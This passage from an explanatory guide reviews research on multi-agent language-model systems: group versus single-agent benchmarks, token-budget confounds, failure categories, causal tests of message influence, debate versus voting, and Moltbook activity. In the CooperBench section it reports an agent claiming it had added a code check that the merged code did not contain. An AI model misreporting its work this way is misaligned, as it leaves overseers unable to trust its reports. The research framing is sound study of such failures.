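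A company can make this choice only for its own side of an exchange. The freight company's agent received the contents of the shop's order, and A2A doesn't limit how long the company may keep them or who there may read them. A shop that wants such limits has to put them in its contract with the freight company.

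## When several agents do better than one, and how they fail

Dividing a job among several agents tends to help when each can finish its part without waiting for the others, but one agent usually does better when every step depends on the step before. If a divided job goes wrong, logs can help a reviewer find where.

### Which tasks gain from more agents

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared a single agent with four kinds of group on six benchmarks. They used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. In the main experiment, all the agents in a group ran on one model, so they were copies. A group normally had three workers:

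- In an independent group, the workers never communicate, and an aggregator joins their outputs without comparing them.
- In a centralised group, an orchestrator assigns the work and checks the results.
- In a decentralised group, the workers discuss the task over several rounds and settle on an answer.
- A hybrid group has an orchestrator and also lets the workers message each other.

The table shows average success rates on five of the benchmarks.

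| Benchmark | One agent | Best kind of group | Worst kind of group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent (questions for a junior analyst) | 34.9% | Centralised, 63.1% | Independent, about 55% |
| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 31.8% | Decentralised, 34.7% | Independent, about 21% |
| WorkBench (office tasks with 16 tools) | 62.9% | Decentralised, 66.4% | Independent, about 56% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing reported software faults) | 52.2% | Hybrid, 51.1% | Independent, 44.4% |
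| PlanCraft (making items in the game Minecraft) | 56.8% | Hybrid, 34.6% | Independent, 17.0% |

On the sixth benchmark, Terminal-Bench, centralised groups scored 27.8%, compared with 34.4% for a single agent. Independent groups did about as well as the single agent. Terminal-Bench and SWE-bench Verified had only 20 tasks each, so small differences in their scores mean little.

The finance questions divide well because one agent can study regulatory news while another reads company filings and a third looks at the effects on operations. PlanCraft tasks divide poorly. To make a diorite wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the material and crafted the item in three turns. A centralised group assigned one agent to research the recipe, another to check an inventory that every agent could already see, and a third to craft the item. Only the third agent's work was necessary. Some of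 the loss on PlanCraft therefore comes from dividing a job that had no separate parts, and an orchestrator free to do the whole job itself might have avoided that loss.

Kim and colleagues also report that independent groups amplify errors 17.2 times and centralised groups 4.4 times. These figures estimate how much extra work errors caused during a run, not the number of wrong answers. On average, independent groups failed 63% of tasks, only about 1.2 times the single-agent rate of 53%. An orchestrator's checks helped most with forgotten facts. Agents left out something established earlier in 24.1% of cases in independent groups and 8.3% in centralised ones. Coordination failures, such as misread messages and conflicting assignments, were most common in hybrid groups, at 12.4% compared with 1.8% in centralised groups.

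Kim and colleagues conclude that extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of tasks. They call this their most robust finding, but the statistical support is weaker than that suggests. Their data come from only six benchmarks, and when they allow for this, the term that represents diminishing returns is no longer significant (p = 0.105). The analysis still shows that groups do better on tasks that a single agent also finds easier, as one would expect. Contrary to the 45% rule, decentralised groups also improved slightly on WorkBench, where the base was 63%. The 45% figure gives builders a reason to test a single agent first, but it isn't a reliable limit.

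The advice also goes out of date quickly. A formula fitted to the nine models correctly predicted the best arrangement in 87% of held-out test cases, but for all three newer models it wrongly predicted that hybrid groups would do best on BrowseComp-Plus. The best groups raised scores from 45% to 48% for GPT-5.2, from 36% to 50% for Gemini 3 Pro and from 34% to 48% for Gemini 3 Flash. All three models had the same score on a general index of ability, so a model's overall ability is a poor guide to how much it gains from working in a group.

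There is no agreed best number of agents either. In Kim and colleagues' tests, groups of Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven agents, while decentralised groups of the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro did best with fewer. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports that teams building web applications used the fewest tokens per agent when they had around eight agents, but the team size that uses the fewest tokens per agent may not produce the best software.

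### How a larger budget can look like teamwork

Like Anthropic's 90.2% gain, some of the results above may be due only to the group using more tokens. Kim and colleagues say their systems were matched for total reasoning tokens, but their appendix allows a single agent 10 iterations and a group of three workers up to 45 (3 per worker in each of 5 rounds), not counting the orchestrator's. On average, centralised groups succeeded about as often as single agents but had less than a third as many successes per thousand tokens, which suggests they used about three times as many tokens. The finance result may therefore be partly due to extra work, and a single agent with 45 iterations would have been a useful comparison.

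Tran and Kiela (2026) controlled the budget more strictly in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*. They used questions that require several linked facts and limited thinking tokens, the text a model writes while reasoning. Prompts and final answers didn't count toward the limit. The single agent got the whole allowance in one call. In the closest group arrangement, a planner split the question into steps and a chain of workers shared the allowance equally, so four workers under a 1,000-token limit would get 250 each. Four other arrangements included debate and a choice among separate answers. The table shows average accuracy over two benchmarks and four models: Qwen3-30B, a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, and Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro.

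| Limit on thinking tokens | One agent | Chain of workers | Best of the five group arrangements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 36.4% | 37.0% |
| 500 | 39.0% | 37.6% | 38.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 37.9% | 38.8% |
| 2,000 | 42.1% | 38.9% | 40.3% |
| 5,000 | 42.7% | 38.6% | 42.0% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 38.7% | 42.3% |

The groups clearly beat the single agent only at 100 tokens, where the models barely reason. At the largest token budgets, the best group was almost level with the single agent, so the result is a reason not to expect a gain from using a group, but it doesn't show that groups always lose.

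The systems could use fewer tokens than the limit. With Gemini 2.5 Flash and a 1,000-token cap, the chain wrote roughly twice as much visible reasoning as the single agent and still did worse. Of 1,175 questions, the single agent got 124 right that the chain missed, and the chain got 72 right that the single agent missed. The chain considered more possible answers but strayed further from the question.

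Groups of agents did outperform single agents in some cases. With Gemini 2.5 Pro and a 5,000-token cap, debating agents scored 47.0% on the harder benchmark, compared with 41.9% for a single agent. The single agent's score rose to 45.5% when it was prompted to list ambiguities and compare interpretations before answering. Much of the apparent benefit of debate may therefore come from making the model think for longer.

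Tran and Kiela explain the general pattern with a result from information theory called the data processing inequality. Let Y be the correct answer, C the full text available to a single agent, and M a message that an agent writes from C. Then

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. A message can't contain more information about the answer than the text it was written from. An ideal reader of C would therefore do at least as well as an ideal reader of M.

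Real models aren't ideal readers. When Tran and Kiela replaced 70% of the context's tokens with random ones, the chain of workers did better than the single agent, perhaps because working in steps helped filter out the noise. Appending irrelevant sentences narrowed the single agent's lead but didn't remove it. The inequality also assumes that the single agent already has all the text, so it doesn't rule out a gain from research subagents opening pages that a single agent might never reach.

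### Setting up a fair comparison

Suppose a builder has 200 typical tasks and wants to know whether four agents that message each other are worth using. The builder needs to compare at least four setups, all with the same model, tools and tasks. The results here are invented.

| Arrangement | Tokens per task | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| One agent, usual budget | 100,000 | 80 (40%) |
| One agent, the group's budget | 400,000 | 104 (52%) |
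| Four agents without messages, and a step that picks one answer | 400,000 | 110 (55%) |
| Four agents with messages | 400,000 | 114 (57%) |

Of the 17 percentage points between the top and bottom rows, 12 come from the larger budget, as the second row shows. Another 3 come from having four separate attempts, and only 2 from letting the agents communicate. Comparing only the top and bottom rows would credit all 17 points to the group.

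The token count has to include everything the arrangement uses. In the third row, four agents might use 95,000 tokens each, and choosing between their answers might use another 20,000. In the bottom row, each agent might have only 85,000, because planning and messages take up 60,000. The single agent in the second row also has to use its full allowance. If it stops after 150,000 tokens, the program can prompt it to check its work or start a second attempt.

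Even then, 200 tasks are too few to measure the effect of the messages. The standard error of the difference between two success rates near 56% is √(2 × 0.56 × 0.44 / 200), or about 5 percentage points, so a difference of 2 points could easily be due to chance. Running every arrangement on the same tasks and comparing the results task by task usually reduces this error, but the builder would probably still need many more tasks.

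The decision also depends on how serious a failure would be. The messaging group uses 300,000 more tokens per task than the ordinary single agent and solves 17 more tasks in every 100, so each additional solved task takes about 1.8 million extra tokens. That may be reasonable for a security fault but far too many for a product description.

### Coding agents that have to fit their work together

Most of these benchmarks test whether a group can reach one answer. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) instead tests whether two copies of a model can each add a feature to the same software. Its 652 tasks use 12 open-source libraries. The two features are compatible but usually affect overlapping code. Each agent is told only about its own feature and works on a separate copy of the code, but it can message its partner at any time. A program then merges the two sets of changes and runs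 the tests for both features.

Pairs of GPT-5 agents and pairs of Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents succeeded on about 25% of tasks, roughly half the rate of a single agent that implemented both features. Each agent could take up to 100 actions, so a pair had more in total, and the action limit is unlikely to explain the pairs' lower success rate.

Pairs of agents that could message each other didn't succeed significantly more often than pairs that couldn't. Messaging reduced merge conflicts, but it took up to 20% of the agents' steps. The agents were fairly good at agreeing on which lines each would edit, but they often failed to agree on what the code should do. In one case, two agents kept to separate line ranges but never discussed the parameter values their features would use, and the merged code failed.

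Early and specific messages seemed to help agents avoid merge conflicts. Conflicts occurred in 29.4% of runs where an agent sent a plan in its first turn, and in 51.5% of other runs. Agents also mentioned line numbers more often in runs without conflicts. The difference for early plans held at seven of eight difficulty levels, which suggests it wasn't only because easy tasks could produce both good plans and clean merges.

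Khatua and colleagues read 50 failed runs to find the causes. In 42%, one agent had clearly explained its work and the other acted as if that work didn't exist. In 32%, an agent didn't do what it had promised. One agent said it would add a check at lines 100 to 104 and later reported this as done, but the merged code didn't contain the check. In the remaining 26%, the agents failed to exchange information, for example when one didn't reply to a direct question.

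Success on 46 tasks fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. Some of this drop might occur without any coordination trouble. If each agent added one feature, and each feature succeeded independently at the rate implied by the two-agent result (√0.686, or 83%), three agents would succeed 57% of the time and four 47%. The measured rates are well below these, so coordination probably got harder with more agents.

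These tasks were especially hard because the agents worked on separate copies of the code, so neither could open its partner's work to check a claim, as agents in Carlini's compiler project or a Claude Code team can. As a partial remedy, Khatua and colleagues suggest that isolated agents paste the exact function signature into the message, so that the partner has something definite to build on. Both leading models in the study date from 2025, so a builder should repeat the comparison with a current one before relying on the 25% figure.

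### The failure categories of 2025

In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (March 2025), Cemri and colleagues examined records of runs from seven frameworks and identified 14 kinds of failure in three categories. Many later studies use this scheme to classify failures. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) puts the collection at 1,642 runs. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports how common each category was, but for just over 200 runs, so these shares may come from an earlier version.

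- System design, 42% of failures. Agents have unclear tasks or roles, or don't follow them. The PlanCraft group that assigned an agent to check a visible inventory would fit here. In a log, this can appear as a subagent whose output no later step uses.
- Misalignment between agents, 37%. An agent withholds information, ignores another's input or goes ahead without asking about something unclear. In CooperBench, one agent announced where it would insert a set of global filters, and its partner wrote code as if the filters would never exist. The log shows a delivered message and no change in the receiver's actions.
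- Task verification, 21%. Agents stop too early or accept a result without checking it properly. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a pipeline that produced a confident probability although the later agents never checked whether the earlier ones had found real evidence. In such a log, no step opens the evidence before the final answer.

The categories can be hard to separate in practice. The missing number in the freight audit fits all three, since the lead didn't ask for it, the stock agent left it out and the shipping agent didn't check. Cemri and colleagues' labels were still fairly consistent, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.88, where 1 means perfect agreement after allowing for chance.

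The scheme is now mainly useful as a checklist, since the shares describe older models and frameworks such as AutoGen and ChatDev. One of its broader claims, that stronger models alone would not remove all these failures, has held up better. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) attributes this claim to Cemri and colleagues, who argued that even capable individuals can fail in a badly structured organisation. CooperBench gives this some support, since its agents could often write both features alone but failed when working in pairs.

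The scheme also assumes that the agents share an orchestrator and a workspace. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) extends it to agents that serve different people and hold private information, as in the freight example. Some of the failures it describes have no counterpart in the older list. For example, an agent may never discover that another has the ability it needs, or may discover it only if the request uses the right words. Both are plausible risks when a model chooses an agent from the descriptions on Agent Cards.

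### Cognition's case against parallel agents, and its revision

Yan (2025), writing for Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, argued in *Don't Build Multi-Agents* that parallel agents make conflicting decisions because they can't see one another's work. In Yan's example, a lead agent divides the task of copying the game Flappy Bird between two subagents. One builds a background that looks like Super Mario Bros., and the other builds a bird that doesn't move like the one in the game. Giving both subagents the user's original request would reduce the misunderstanding, but they could still choose clashing visual styles.

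Yan drew two principles from this. Agents should share the full record of their work, because individual messages leave too much out. Every action also contains unstated decisions, which cause trouble when they conflict. Yan therefore defaulted to one agent that does the whole job in sequence. If the history outgrows the context window, another model condenses it into key events and decisions.

The argument for separate contexts comes from a different kind of task. Anthropic's research subagents, described the day after Yan's article appeared, gather information and don't edit a shared product. Their unstated decisions matter less because only the lead agent writes the report. Separate context windows also avoid the loss of accuracy that occurs as a window fills.

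Ten months later, Yan (2026) accepted part of this case in *Multi-Agents*. Cognition had found several arrangements that worked. In most of them, one agent makes all the changes and others advise it or check its work. Cognition's review agent finds an average of two bugs in each set of changes that Devin proposes, and about 58% of them are severe. The review works best when the reviewer starts without the coding agent's context, an exception to the advice to share everything. The reviewer then has less text to read and has to work out what the code does from the code itself, so it may question an insecure instruction that the coding agent followed.

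Yan also plays down the risk that two copies will share a blind spot, arguing that any shared bias comes from training and that training is now of high quality. The bug count doesn't test this, because it includes only the bugs the reviewer caught. Counting the bugs that people or a different model found afterwards would be a better test. Cognition also ran Claude and GPT models together and saw gains on the hardest problems, but Yan gives no figures for those gains, and the company sells the product in question.

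The rule of one writer fits the controlled comparisons fairly well. Workers on Finance Agent gathered separate information and did much better, while pairs in CooperBench both edited the code and did worse. Carlini's 16 agents, which built a compiler, are the obvious exception. Yan responds that a compiler has a simple test of success, which most commercial software lacks. Anthropic's later advice to start with the simplest design that could work is closer to Yan's original caution.

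For larger jobs, a manager Devin can now divide the work among child agents and combine their results. Yan still considers open networks of negotiating agents "mostly a distraction". Even with a manager, Cognition had to correct several habits. Managers gave overly detailed instructions about code they didn't know well, and agents assumed their children had information nobody had sent them. In 2025, Yan expected agents to learn to communicate with each other as a by-product of communicating better with people, but in 2026 the unsolved problems included how a child agent can report a discovery that should change what the other children are doing.

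## How to test whether copies adapt to one another

A builder can turn Cognition's unsolved problem into an experiment. After one copy reports a discovery to another, the builder can rerun the second copy from just before it acts, change only the report, and see whether it acts differently.

### Replacing one message

1. Choose a moment when a copy has received a message, m, and is about to act. Save everything else that could affect it, including its prompt, the conversation so far, tool results and files. Call all of this x.
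2. Before looking at any results, choose an action to count, a. It should be something that code can recognise, such as opening a particular file.
3. Restart the copy from x many times with m, and equally many times with a substitute message, m′. Reset the files after each run.
4. Compare how often the copy takes the action in the two sets of runs.

The result is the difference between P(a | x, do(m)) and P(a | x, do(m′)). The "do" is causal notation meaning that the experimenter inserted the message. In an ordinary log, as in the freight audit, the receiver may have learned the same fact independently. Restarting from x gives the receiver the same evidence in both sets of runs, so only the message can explain a difference beyond chance.

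The method comes from research on agents that develop their own signals. *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (2019) warned that a message can contain information the receiver never uses, and recommended changing the message and measuring the receiver's next action. A review, *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (2020), distinguishes "positive signaling", where a message reflects what the sender sees or does, from "positive listening", where the message affects the receiver. A log that includes message text can give good evidence of signaling, but detecting listening normally requires an experiment.

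What the test measures depends on what replaces the real message. *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?* (Zhang and Emu, 2026) compared a real message with three alternatives: no message, a message of similar length about a different problem, and a message that the receiver generated for itself with the same amount of computation. The agents in the paper sent each other a model's internal numbers instead of text, but the same comparisons work for text.

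On school mathematics problems, the real message lowered Qwen3-4B's accuracy by 1 percentage point compared with no message, while a message about the wrong problem lowered it by 6.2 points. The 5.2-point difference shows that the receiver was using the content, even though the channel as a whole brought no benefit. On competition mathematics, the real message raised the same model's accuracy by 15 points. A message about the wrong problem raised it by 8.3 points, which leaves 6.7 points for the right content. That test had only 60 problems, so the split is imprecise.

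Comparing the sender's message with one the receiver writes itself is especially useful when the agents are copies, because a copy may be able to work out what another copy would have told it. On the school problems, the sender's message did no better than the receiver's own.

*Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (Lorè, Zhu and Heydari, 2026) reports a similar test with text. Pairs of agents on the same small open-weight model chose A or B in each of ten rounds, and in some games they exchanged a one-sentence message before choosing. With Qwen 2.5, the partner's latest message reduced expected switching between A and B by 12.9 points compared with no message. Irrelevant text in the format of a partner's message increased switching by 8.2 points, while the agent's own message, relabelled as its partner's, reduced it by 13.1 points. The reduction seems to have depended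 on a relevant message attributed to the partner, but not on information that only the partner had.

A test that replaces a single message can also miss effects that build up. For another model, Granite 3.3, messages reduced switching by 73.5 points over whole games, but replacing only the latest message made almost no difference. Lorè and colleagues think earlier messages and the history they created probably explain the difference between the two results. A builder who finds no effect from one message should also run the whole job with the channel turned off.

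### Why matching actions prove little

The copies in the two-bug example chose the same bug 82% of the time with no channel, so a match in a log doesn't show that a message caused it. Lorè and colleagues found an even more misleading pattern in one of their games, where each agent could see its partner's earlier choices but couldn't send messages. In 591 of 600 pairs of Qwen agents, both agents always alternated between A and B, and in 73% of those pairs they did so in step, both choosing A and then both choosing B.

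A tendency not to repeat one's last answer would produce this pattern without any plan, though a reviewer could easily take it for an agreed one. Both agents would have scored more by always choosing A. With messages, the switching rate across all four models and four games fell from 63.8% to 18.9%, and average scores rose. However, switching increased in 5 of the 96 combinations of model, game and story.

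Copies can also match because one option stands out. The economist Schelling called such an option a focal point, and *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026) applies the idea to language models.

Agreement can become less reliable evidence that an answer is correct once agents communicate. In *Counterfactual Graph for Multi-Agent LLM Calibration*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) studied panels of agents that answer questions by majority vote. Averaged over five benchmarks and five arrangements, the share of agents backing an answer differed from accuracy by about 18 percentage points. The vote share understated accuracy when agents answered mathematics problems independently, because the agents that were wrong gave different answers. It overstated accuracy when agents answered in a chain on a test of common misconceptions. These two cases also used different questions, so Huang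 and colleagues compare each panel with the same agents answering the same question without communication.

A builder can get a baseline more easily from existing logs by pairing copies from two different runs of the same job, since these copies never exchanged anything. If copies in the same run match 84% of the time and copies from different runs match 82% of the time, the exchange added only about 2 percentage points. The runs need identical starting inputs, because a date or ticket number that varies between runs would make copies from different runs match less often.

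### The test on a team of three

Suppose three copies are updating an online shop, one on the database, one on the web pages and one on the tests. The database copy renames a column from "price" to "price_eur" and tells the page copy. The page copy's open files still show the old name, though it could look up the new one. The builder restarts the page copy 100 times with each of four messages and counts how often its code uses the new name. The results are invented.

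| Message to the page copy | Runs that use the new name |
|---|---|
| None | 32 |
| A message of the same length from another job | 40 |
| A note the page copy wrote to itself with the same token budget | 55 |
| The database copy's message | 90 |

The real message adds 58 points over no message. Of these, 50 come from its content and 8 from receiving any message, although a difference of 8 could easily be chance with 100 runs each. A note that the page copy writes to itself adds 23 points, perhaps by reminding it to check the column names. The database copy's message adds 35 points more than that.

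The number of runs needed depends mostly on the size of the change. If the action occurs at rate p with one message and rate q with the other, each message needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (p − q)²

runs. The constants give a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference.

| Rate with the substitute | Rate with the real message | Runs for each message |
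|---|---|---|
| 40% | 90% | 11 |
| 40% | 60% | 95 |
| 40% | 50% | 385 |
| 40% | 45% | 1,529 |

The formula underestimates the number of runs needed when samples are very small, so 20 runs would be safer than 11. Detecting a 20-point change takes 190 restarts in total. At 50,000 tokens of context each, those restarts use 9.5 million input tokens, though caching should make most of them cheaper.

Three copies have six possible links, since each can write to the other two. If the builder tests all six at the 5% level and none has an effect, there is a 26% chance of at least one false alarm (1 − 0.95<sup>6</sup>). Dividing the 5% by six corrects for this but raises the number of runs needed from 95 to about 146. Testing both directions shows whether two copies adapt to each other or only one adapts.

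All these runs start from one moment in one job, so they can't show how often messages matter across the team's work. To measure that, the builder needs to start runs from many different moments, perhaps a few from each.

### Riedl's guessing game

Copies can also adapt to one another without sending messages if they receive feedback that depends on what all of them did. Riedl (2025) studied this in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* with a game in which ten GPT-4.1 agents each guess a whole number from 0 to 50. The guesses have to add up to a hidden target. After each round, every agent is told only whether the total was too high or too low, not what the others guessed or how many agents are in the group.

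Agents that all reason alike get stuck. If ten agents need their guesses to add up to 247 and each guesses 25, the total of 250 is too high. If each then guesses 24, the total of 240 is too low. The group can succeed if seven agents guess 25 and three guess 24, but nobody tells them who should guess which.

Riedl ran 200 groups with each of three prompts. The plain prompt explained the game and recommended guessing the midpoint of the remaining range. The persona prompt also gave each agent a character, such as a Serbian quantum computing engineer in Berlin. The third prompt added an instruction to consider what others might guess and to complement the group.

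The measures rely on mutual information, the quantity in Tran and Kiela's inequality. They address three questions:

- Do two agents' current guesses together give information about their next guesses that neither gives alone? Riedl calls this synergy. With a lamp that is lit only when two switches are in different positions, neither switch alone may tell you anything about the lamp, but the two together settle it.
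- Does the group's current error predict its next error better than the agents' separate guesses do when their contributions are added up?
- How well do three agents' guesses together predict the group's next error, and does the third agent add anything to the best pair?

As baselines, Riedl shuffled the guesses between agents and across rounds, and also simulated agents that always guess the midpoint.

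Success rates didn't differ significantly between the three prompts. Groups showed some synergy with every prompt, but three agents' guesses contained detectable information about the group's next error only with the third. The third agent's guesses added no information beyond the best pair's. Groups with the third prompt also had the most agents with distinct habits, such as guessing consistently high. One agent reasoned that if others guessed higher, "my 8 will help cover the lower part safely."

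The statistical evidence is uneven. Only 3.5% of individual groups passed a test at the 5% level on the question about the group's error, which is fewer than chance would usually produce, so the claim depends on results pooled over many groups. The synergy result for the third prompt also changed with the method. When Riedl sorted guesses into three levels instead of two, synergy was significant against the midpoint baseline (p = 0.025) but not after removing time trends (p = 0.991).

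Riedl doesn't claim that a group beats a single agent at this game. The measures show what predicts later behaviour, not what causes it. The study does support the claim that the added instruction changed the groups' behaviour, because Riedl assigned the prompts experimentally. However, that instruction also told agents to take complementary roles. Results varied by model too. Llama 3.1 8B mostly kept swinging between too high and too low, and Qwen3 agents could get stuck reasoning endlessly as they tried to reconcile the midpoint strategy with the group's feedback.

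The game also shows a limit of the replacement test. If a builder changed one agent's feedback from "too high" to "too low", the agent would almost certainly change its guess, but so would a simple program that ignores other agents. Joint adaptation also requires the actions to fit together better, so the builder has to measure the team's result as well as the receiver's action. In the shop example, that means checking whether the pages work with the renamed column.

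### How much of debate is voting

In a typical debate among copies of a model, each copy answers a question, then reads the others' answers and revises its own over several rounds. The majority answer wins. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) compared debate with voting before any exchange, using five copies of a model and seven benchmarks. The table shows average accuracy when every copy can read all the others' answers.

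| Method | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Vote without debate | 76.9% | 72.4% |
| Two rounds of debate, then a vote | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Five rounds of debate, then a vote | 70.5% | 67.6% |

Choi and colleagues tested nine versions of debate with each model, and voting had a higher average score than any of them. For Qwen, nearly all the gap comes from one benchmark, arithmetic, where voting scored 99% and two rounds of debate scored 76%. On the other six benchmarks, voting averaged 73.2% and debate 73.4%. With Llama, voting still led by about 2.5 points on those six. These results are stronger evidence that debate adds little than that it does harm.

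Choi and colleagues explain the result with a simplified model in which each copy's belief is like an urn of balls. Suppose six balls stand for the right answer and four for a wrong one, so the copy gives the right answer with probability 0.6. It reads an answer from another copy with the same belief and adds a ball for that answer. With probability 0.6 its belief in the right answer rises to 7/11, and with probability 0.4 it falls to 6/11. The average is 0.6 × 7/11 + 0.4 × 6/11, which is still 0.6. This makes the belief a martingale, a quantity whose expected next value equals its current value.

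Debate can make the majority vote less accurate even if each copy is as accurate as before. If five copies are each right 60% of the time and answer independently, the majority is right 68% of the time. If debate makes all five converge on one answer, and each is still right 60% of the time, the majority is right only 60% of the time.

The theorem assumes that the answers a copy reads are, on average, as likely to be right as its own. It also gives every answer equal weight, whatever argument comes with it. If a copy could recognise a correct proof, it would move towards the right answer, and debate would help. The copies' average accuracy stayed roughly flat from round to round, so these small models apparently rarely did this. A 32-billion-parameter model gave a similar result on two benchmarks, but neither test establishes how current frontier models would do.

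Debate could clearly be improved. Choi and colleagues raised Qwen's average after five rounds to 82.9% by stopping copies from abandoning a right answer, but this requires knowing the right answer in advance. A practical version, in which copies sometimes adopted the previous round's majority answer, reached at most 76.3%, slightly below simple voting. Debate beat voting on medical questions, by 84.2% to 82.4%, when the copies had different professional roles.

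The best way to reach a decision may also depend on the task. *Voting or Consensus?* (2025) reports that voting improved results by 13.2% on reasoning tasks and consensus improved them by 2.8% on knowledge tasks.

### Why a copy is a weak check on a copy

Voting works best when the voters make different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong. The errors were correlated, especially among more accurate models and among models with the same developer or base architecture. Copies also share their weights, so their errors are probably at least as strongly correlated.

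Adding more copies doesn't solve the problem that the two customs brokers' agents had. Suppose a model is wrong 2% of the time on nine-tenths of its questions and 82% of the time on the rest, which it tends to misread. Its overall error rate is 10%. If five agents with the same error rate but unrelated mistakes took a vote, the majority would be wrong only 0.9% of the time. With five copies of this model, the majority would be wrong 9.6% of the time, hardly better than a single copy.

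The replacement test can measure how good a reviewing copy is. The builder gives it correct work in some runs and faulty work in others, and compares how often it rejects each. The faults should be real mistakes the model made that people or tests found later, because a copy may easily catch artificial mistakes and still miss the ones it would make itself.

### Telling a copy that its partner is a copy

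A copy might also act differently because it believes that its partner is a copy. Every model that Sinishaw and colleagues tested knew this about its partner, so we can't tell from the results whether knowing it helped. Playing against one known copy was also much easier than playing in larger groups. In games between two teams of two or three copies, with three options each, nearly all the open-weight models scored below the game-theoretic benchmark. The two commercial models didn't play the team games.

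*The AI in the Mirror* (2025) had models play a game in which they contributed to a shared pool, and varied whether the prompt described the other player as the model itself or as "another AI agent". In the two-player version, GPT-4o played Claude Sonnet 4, and Llama 4 Maverick played Qwen3, so the claim that a model was playing itself was false. Contributions changed in five or six of the nine combinations of prompts. In the first study, the change was never more than 4 points. When told they were playing themselves, most models contributed less if their instructions emphasised the group, and more if their instructions were selfish. Being told that its partner is a copy therefore has some effect on a model, but doesn't reliably make it more cooperative.

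A model might also react to being told that its partner is an AI of any kind. *LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans* (2025) separates this effect from any reaction to a copy by describing opponents as humans, as AIs or as AIs like the model itself. A builder can do the same by changing one line of x and keeping the message the same.

### The test in four arrangements

The model's weights stay fixed in all four of these arrangements, so any adaptation depends on text that a copy can read.

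| Arrangement | What to replace | What can adapt | How long it can last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated copies | No message exists | Nothing | Not at all |
| Subagents that only report | One subagent's report | The lead, and later subagents through its instructions | The rest of the lead's session |
| Peers with a mailbox | One message | The receiver, and the sender if it gets a reply | As long as the message or its results stay in use |
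| Copies with lasting shared memory | One stored entry | Any later copy that reads the entry | Until someone removes the entry or copies stop retrieving it |

If copies are supposed to be isolated, the builder can test whether they are. Copies from the same run should match no more often than copies from different runs with the same inputs. If they match more often, they may be sharing a folder, log or data store that the builder forgot about.

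When subagents only report to a lead, the builder replaces one report and checks whether the lead's next instruction changes. If it changes in 60% of runs, and a changed instruction always changes what the next subagent does, then the first subagent influences the next one in 60% of runs, although the two never communicate directly. This influence should disappear if the builder holds the instruction fixed. Subagents that are already running shouldn't change. The lead's adaptation lasts until its session ends or the program cuts the report from its context, unless the lead has saved the finding to a file.

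Peers with a mailbox can adapt to one another while both are still working. To see how long a message affects the receiver, the builder can let each run continue and compare the receiver's actions 1, 5 and 20 steps later. The effect may fade when the program condenses the conversation, or persist because the receiver has already changed some code. The builder can't run this test on messages that OpenAI's hosted multi-agent API encrypts, unless the agents communicate through a function in the builder's own program.

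Lasting memory allows a copy to adapt to a session that ended weeks earlier. The earlier copy can't adapt in return, though later sessions can revise what it wrote. To test for this adaptation, the builder starts new sessions with two versions of the memory store that differ in one entry. Not every session will retrieve the entry. If 30% do, and reading it raises the rate of an action from 40% to 90%, the average rate across all sessions rises only to 55%. Detecting that increase takes about 170 sessions with each version, compared with about 11 if every session read the entry. The builder should also log which sessions retrieved the entry, because the fix depends on whether sessions fail to retrieve it or read it and ignore it.

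## What agents did with open message boards: Moltbook and the July 2026 OpenAI incident

In the arrangements above, a builder decides which copies can write to each other. In two cases in 2026, large numbers of agents wrote to a common board without an orchestrator. One was Moltbook, a public forum for agents that different people run for their own purposes. The other board appeared in July during an OpenAI security evaluation, where nearly all the agents were copies of one model and many were stuck on the same kind of problem. Most of the evidence on both comes from reading what the agents wrote, which is weaker evidence than the replacement test provides but covers far more agents.

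### Moltbook: many comments and few conversations

Moltbook opened on 28 January 2026 as a Reddit-style forum for AI agents only. Agents post in topic communities, comment on posts and reply to comments. *Weaker Coherence, Weaker Reciprocity* (2026) counted 3.25 million posts and 17.7 million comments by 31 July, about 5.4 comments per post.

Agents on Moltbook commented on most posts but rarely replied to comments. In data up to 8 February, *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) found comments on 81% of posts. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) reports an average of 7.7 direct replies per post, but only 6.5% of comments received any reply.

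Two agents can adapt to each other only if information goes both ways. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* found that when one agent had replied to another, the other had ever replied back in about 20% of cases. *Form Without Function* (2026) gives 30% to 60% as the usual range for Reddit. Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, reports a much larger gap, with reciprocity 23 times lower among autonomous agents than in human networks. The size of the gap therefore depends heavily on which accounts and links a study counts, but agents on Moltbook do seem to reciprocate less than people do. *Weaker Coherence, Weaker Reciprocity*, which has the longest run of data, also found mostly one-way exchanges on Moltbook and many more two-way ones on Reddit.

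The agents' schedules may explain part of this. OpenClaw, the framework behind Moltbook's agents, typically wakes an agent every four hours or more to check the forum. Li found that 85.9% of first contacts between agents came through new posts. An agent that comments on the newest posts and then goes dormant may never return to read the replies. A builder who wants conversations could wake an agent whenever it receives a reply.

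The comment totals also overstate how many agents were responding. In Li's 14 days of data, four accounts wrote 32% of all comments, often within a second of one another. Their share fell to 0.5% after the platform intervened.

### Whether Moltbook's agents changed one another

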